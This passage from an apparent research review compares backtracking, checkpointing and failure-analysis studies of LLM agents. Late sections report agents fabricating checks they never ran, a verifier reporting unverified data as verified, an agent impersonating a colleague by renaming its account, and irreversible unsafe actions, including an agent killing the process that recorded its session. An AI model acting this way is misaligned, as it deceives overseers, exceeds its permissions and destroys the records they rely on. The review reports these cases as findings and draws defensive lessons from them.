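| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

In a further test, the researchers chose the agent's first step. The methods performed about equally well after a correct first step, and all of them failed after a trap. The difference in their performance therefore came mostly from how they began.

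The paper also proves that choosing the option with the highest immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent scores one option at 0.9 and another at 0.8. One can always construct a task in which the 0.9 option leads to a dead end and the 0.8 option leads to a reward of any size. Keeping the best five options doesn't remove the danger, because the task can offer five attractive dead ends and a sixth option that scores lower but is correct. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real tasks are built this way.

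FLARE works only if the result of each step is known or can be simulated. That is easy in a database of facts and much harder for a supervisor choosing how to clean meter files. The study also didn't save or restore checkpoints, so its recovery rates are for agents working without them. Its findings add to the AgentRewind results by giving a reason to keep early checkpoints. If the first error comes at the first or second step, returning to the middle of the run leaves that error in place.

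### Who decides to go back

AgentRewind leaves the decision to the agent doing the work. Three other systems handle it differently, and their results show that the decision matters as much as the ability to restore.

*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One model plans and another acts. A third role, the Tracker, checks the screen after each action, updates the plan, and decides whether to continue, go back or stop. The system goes back through ordinary actions such as closing a window or clicking through to an earlier page. The Tracker then checks whether this worked, and the planner writes a new plan that avoids the failed path.

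The system completed 28.2% of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, and 26.3% when the team removed only the backtracking. Few experiments isolate backtracking this well, but the gain is just seven tasks and there is no sign that the team repeated the runs. Removing the whole Tracker lowered the score to 23.6%, so keeping the plan up to date may have helped at least as much as backtracking.

The gain is modest partly because the system's way of returning to earlier states is unreliable. It went back on 35.8% of tasks, and only 65.5% of those returns reached a usable state. Restoring a saved copy of the machine would have been more reliable. The planner and Tracker also both used GPT-4o, an old model, and a stronger planner might make better use of a second attempt. Lu and colleagues observed that when a desktop agent notices an error, the cause usually lies several steps back, which fits the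 finding about early commitments.

Going back too often can do more harm than good. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent later published under the name *WebRollback*. After every action, a critic (the same model with a different prompt) decides whether to continue. If it decides not to, the model uses another prompt to choose any earlier page to return to and to summarise what the agent has learned. The harness then reopens that page's address.

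They compared this with an agent that mostly moves forward, though it can go back one page, and with best-first search, which always moves to whichever page has the highest score. On a random sample of 100 tasks with GPT-4o, the results were:

| Method | Tasks completed | Returns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly forward | 38.5% | 0 |
| Best-first search | 32.8% | 7.0 |
| WebRollback | 43.5% | 3.5 |

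Best-first search gave up good paths too early. A page halfway to the answer often shows no sign of being on the right path, so it gets a mediocre score and the agent leaves. WebRollback instructs its critic to go back only when it is sure that a page is unpromising. With a limit of 8 steps, the methods scored about the same, but as the limit rose, WebRollback scored higher than the others.

Reopening a web address restores much less than a checkpoint does. It won't bring back a half-completed form or take an item out of a shopping basket. The original study also includes no test of the method without the critic or without the lessons carried back, so the gain can only be attributed to the method as a whole.

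A model can also learn when to go back. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) presents ReTRAIL, which trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, on four text-based games and simulations. These include Minesweeper, where the player deduces which squares hide mines, and Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The model can return the game to an earlier state at any time. Doing so also restores its context to that point and adds a note about the abandoned attempt.

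Training rewards the note according to

$$r = v^{+} - v^{-},$$

where $v^{-}$ is the progress made on the abandoned path and $v^{+}$ is the progress made after returning. If the old path completed two subgoals and the new one completes three, the note earns a reward of one. When the researchers rewarded only $v^{+}$, success on Minesweeper with up to three attempts fell from 95.3% to 80.2%. A note could then earn credit for progress that the agent would have made anyway.

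They also let models trained by other methods go back within a single attempt. GRPO is a standard way of training a model by reward, and LaMer trains a model to learn from one complete attempt to the next. The table gives the resulting change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Training method | Minesweeper | Sokoban | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
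| LaMer | +1.8 | −1.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| ReTRAIL | +4.7 | +10.9 | +1.3 | +5.3 |

A small model that had not learned when to return to an earlier state gained little from being able to do so, and often did worse, because each call it used to return counted toward its limit of 60. GPT-5.4 benefited from AgentRewind without special training, perhaps because it is a far stronger model and received automatic feedback when its work had failed.

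ReTRAIL's largest gains came from further attempts after a fatal mistake. On Minesweeper, success rose from 63.5% with one attempt to 95.3% with up to three. When the model carried back the raw record of the failed path instead of a note, three attempts reached only 69.7%. This agrees with AgentRewind's result that a short note is better than a full record. But stepping on a mine shows exactly where it is, and the game can then return to the moment before. Few real tasks give such complete information about a failure and also let the agent undo it without lasting harm.

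| System | What triggers a return | What goes back | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The working agent's choice, often after a failed check | Files and context | The agent's notes |
| BEAP-Agent | The Tracker's judgement of the screen | The screen, by ordinary clicks and typing | The failed path and completed subtasks |
| WebRollback | A critic's judgement after each action | The web page and the record of steps | A summary of lessons |
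| ReTRAIL | The trained agent's choice, or a fatal mistake | The game and the context | A note that training has improved |

### Replanning from error messages

An agent that catches a mistake before acting on it does not need to restore an earlier state. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of early check on plans for a simulated household robot. A language model writes the whole plan, about 12 actions long. A program then checks the actions in order against a model of the house and stops at the first impossible one, such as grasping a cup from across the room.

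The usual response to an error is to send the error message back to the language model and ask for a new plan. GAVEL first tries to repair the plan with its own rules, and calls the language model again only for errors that no rule covers. For example, if the robot is too far from the cup, GAVEL inserts a step to walk there. The table gives the success rate on 100 tasks, with the average number of language model calls in brackets.

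| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no correction | 21.8% (1.0) | 41.2% (1.0) |
| Error messages only | 55.4% (3.4) | 76.4% (2.7) |
| Automatic repair only | 67.7% (1.0) | 76.2% (1.0) |
| Repair, then error messages | 88.8% (1.7) | 91.8% (1.5) |

Error messages helped a lot, but a small model often failed to use them correctly even when the solution was obvious. Combining rules with the model worked best because the rules handled the obvious mistakes and left the model with those that required understanding the task.

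Stronger models also benefited from GAVEL. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GAVEL raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. The researchers did not test these two models with error messages alone, so it is unclear how much they needed the automatic repairs.

The method relies on a program that specifies what every action requires and changes. For the schools, a developer could write a rule that divides a reading by 1,000 whenever it is labeled in watt-hours, and the cleaning stage would not need to be retried or return to an earlier stage. The rule would not work on readings with no label.

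## What records of failed runs show

AgentRewind and GAVEL both gave the agent a reliable signal that something was wrong. Researchers have collected logs of agents that failed without such a signal, and traced where each error began, who could have noticed it and what might have fixed it. Most of the logged systems had no dedicated way to reopen a stage or restore a checkpoint, so the logs provide only indirect evidence about backtracking.

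### Two public collections

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a list of failure types called MAST. They read 150 logs closely and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

- faults in the system's design, such as repeating a finished step or not knowing when to stop
- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent reported
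- faults in verification, such as finishing too early or approving wrong work

A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites the original validation, in which the model matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

MAST describes symptoms, while the Who&When collection names a culprit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One and 126 from teams that a program called CaptainAgent had assembled. Each label gives the responsible agent and the decisive step. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive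 if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected. Nobody reran the systems with the correction, which is the experiment the formula describes. The experts spent 84 hours in total, and each was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

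### How far a fault travels

The November 2026 study *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors from their origin to the final failure in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST data. Claude read each log in full and filled in a 38-field record covering where the earliest fault behind the failure entered, how it spread, what contradicted it, who noticed and which remedies might have worked.

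In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. In a 30-step run, that would put the fault at about step 5 and the symptom at about step 25. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%). Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that the agent never ran, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. The watt-hour error would count as a misread observation if the files stated their units.

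The symptom of a failure was a poor guide to its origin. Claude assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The verifier had approved a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, the result of a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and the result of a defective brief in two. A supervisor that knew only that verification had failed could not tell which stage to reopen.

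No person repeated Claude's annotation, so the only human check is a comparison with the decisive steps that people labeled in Who&When. The step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs (59%). It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. It was usually earlier because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

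*MASIF* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using language models as annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 logs for what the study calls implicit failures. Two people audited 45 of these logs and found 21 implicit failures that the model had missed, in 11 of the logs.

### Unused evidence and plans that kept the error

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that no agent acted on the evidence in these 60 runs, which are 88% of the 68. In one of them, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

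An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The system responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

Magentic-One's supervisor, the orchestrator, can detect a problem without fixing it. Its progress ledger checks for loops, which helps explain why 41% of the 29 annotated Magentic-One runs had a flagged problem, compared with 25% of the CaptainAgent runs. But the new plans usually gave the team something different to do without correcting the false assumption behind the loop, and the team got stuck again in a slightly different way. Clearing the workers' contexts can't remove that assumption if the orchestrator carries it over in its own notes.

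Suppose the orchestrator's notes on the schools project wrongly list "all forty files are in kilowatt-hours" as a verified fact. The modelling worker keeps producing implausible results, so the stall counter triggers a new plan to use a different kind of model. The worker then fits that model to the same bad table. To get out of the loop, the orchestrator would have to question the facts behind its plan as well as the next step.

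The finding that no response fully removed an error is weak evidence of how often replanning works, because both collections consist of failed runs. If a new plan had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

In Who&When, 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) also ended for a reason unrelated to the agents' work, when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. A text search of the logs found these cases, so the count does not depend on Claude's judgement.

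The problem affected more than half of the annotated Magentic-One runs, and some of those runs might have recovered if they had continued. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out faults in the environment and the evaluation before blaming an agent.

### When restoring would replay the fault

Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had reached shared state, which restoring the agent would not change.

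In about a fifth of the CaptainAgent teams' runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different version of the user's question. Restoring a worker in those cases would only have given it the same wrong question.

In the schools example, the cause of the unit error determines whether a restore helps. If the cleaning worker overlooked a unit label, going back to the start of cleaning gives it another chance to read the label. If the supervisor told the worker that every file was in kilowatt-hours, the worker would probably repeat the mistake unless the supervisor corrected the instructions before reopening the stage.

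This is evidence against restoring alone, but much weaker evidence against backtracking in general, because a supervisor that returned to the planning stage and rewrote the brief would also be backtracking and might have repaired many of the 56 runs. The estimate also assumes that a model would repeat its faulty plan, although a second attempt may produce a different one. The researchers did not rerun any of the systems to check this. They also did not examine what a restored agent could do with a note about its failure. AgentRewind needed such a note for its gains.

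Another run, outside the 95, shows that restoring an agent's state may not undo its changes to a shared system. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would end the wait but leave the account renamed. The 95 runs took place in sandboxes and didn't affect external systems, so they can't show how often this problem arises.

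### Controls that might have reached the faults

Claude also judged which controls could have detected each fault and acted on the affected state. Several controls could apply to the same run, but Claude named only one as the most direct.

| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the worker did not use | 70 | 11 |
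| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and required evidence before work starts | 64 | 17 |
| Check against the environment | Compares a belief with the actual files or pages | 41 | 17 |
| Stall or stopping rule | Interrupts work that is making no progress | 38 | 14 |
| Record of sources | Rejects any stored claim that has no source | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | Lets a person veto or take over | 31 | 0 |
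| Tests | Check the result against a fixed standard | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint and restore | Returns the agent to a saved state | 1 | 0 |

These counts are better read as upper limits than as predictions. Magentic-One's runs failed even though it already had a rule for detecting stalls. The figure for independent judges largely repeats the finding about unused evidence, because a judge that reads the whole log might catch the failure wherever the log contains a contradiction.

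The single run for checkpoints seems to conflict with the 35 that a restore could have fixed. The figures probably differ because a checkpoint cannot detect a fault. A restore could have fixed those 35 runs only if something else had already found the fault and identified the right moment to return to.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, tested a judge of this kind on real logs from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, cut at various points and without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The judge was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it missed most of the runs that were past that point. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements.

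The improvement supports giving a judge a written task contract. The share of errors caught rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had ignored a stated requirement. The judge still caught far fewer than 74% of failures, although the two studies used different tasks and Zhao's judge had to decide during the run. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery, so a supervisor relying on it would usually learn of a problem late.

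### Successful runs also contain errors

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of single agents on command-line tasks. Including successful runs avoided the main weakness of MAST and Who&When. Claude drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run and decided its final labels.

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The runs became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

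The agent's mistaken belief about where it was working is typical. False premises were the most common type of decisive error, at 30.7%. In 57.9% of cases, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread information available to it. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

Errors were also common in successful runs, and agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of those runs. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to a signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This comparison is better evidence that ignoring a warning matters than failed runs alone could provide.

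However, the size of the gap may be misleading. A successful run never reaches a point where recovery is impossible, so the agent can respond to a problem at any time during the run. In many failed runs, the first sign of a problem came after recovery had become impossible.

Some agents responded to a failure but misjudged its cause. Repairs aimed at the wrong problem made up 39% of all steps agents took after the point of no recovery. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, which the researchers treat as a reason to limit repairs and reconsider the diagnosis. But a long repair may also mean that the task is hard, so a fixed limit could stop some agents that would have succeeded.

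The point of no recovery is also identified in hindsight. It means that the agent did not recover by carrying on, but restoring an earlier state might still have worked. AgentRewind, for example, rescued some runs that had already failed five times in a row.

### Noticing an error does not repair it

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent later noticed it. After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs.

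Whether the agent noticed made little difference within each field:

| Field | Solved after the agent noticed | Solved when the agent did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Command-line work | 18% | 16% |

The researchers attribute the large gap between the fields to feedback. A failing test can lead a software agent to a fix even if the agent never works out what it did wrong, and a passing test confirms the fix. Command-line tasks often lack such checks. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers describe the findings on recovery and noticing as directional. Still, the pattern fits Magentic-One, which often noticed that it was stuck but could not correct the cause.

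Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers. They report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information. They also argue that a single pass-or-fail result reveals less as tasks get longer, which is a reason to check each stage. One person classified the papers, mostly with automatic rules, so the survey is more useful as an overview of the research than as a measurement.

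Uncorrected errors matter more because they tend to cluster. In software repair, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model with invented probabilities to illustrate how much repair could help. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, but this rises to about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error.

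Rahman and colleagues also found that the first mistake can come late in a run. In failed command-line runs, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run lasted 24 steps. In software repair, the medians were step 14 and 23 steps. The command-line figure closely matches Zhao's, but both studies took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so the match is not independent confirmation. About 43% of all failed runs had no identifiable first mistake. Those failures built up gradually, so a supervisor would have no single point to return to.

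### Finding the point to return to

When a run has a clear turning point, a supervisor still has to find it. The best automatic method that Zhang and colleagues tested on Who&When identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time, but the best result for identifying the decisive step was only 14.2%. These tests mainly used GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models did better on Rahman's logs, but the best of six still found the exact step of the first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs.

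A supervisor choosing a stage doesn't need to know the exact step. When guesses up to three steps off counted as correct, the best scores rose to 48.7% and 54.2%. If a stage has dozens of steps, a guess that close would often identify the right stage, although neither study tested this.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to judge each step of a run. They used it to choose among several complete attempts at the same task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2% without any backtracking. They suggest that a verifier could also tell an agent to back out of an error during a run, but they have not tested this.

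Some damage would remain even if the verifier found the right step. The same study found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent killed the process recording its own session. Event logs and checkpoints therefore need to be written by a program the agent can't stop and stored where the agent can't delete them.
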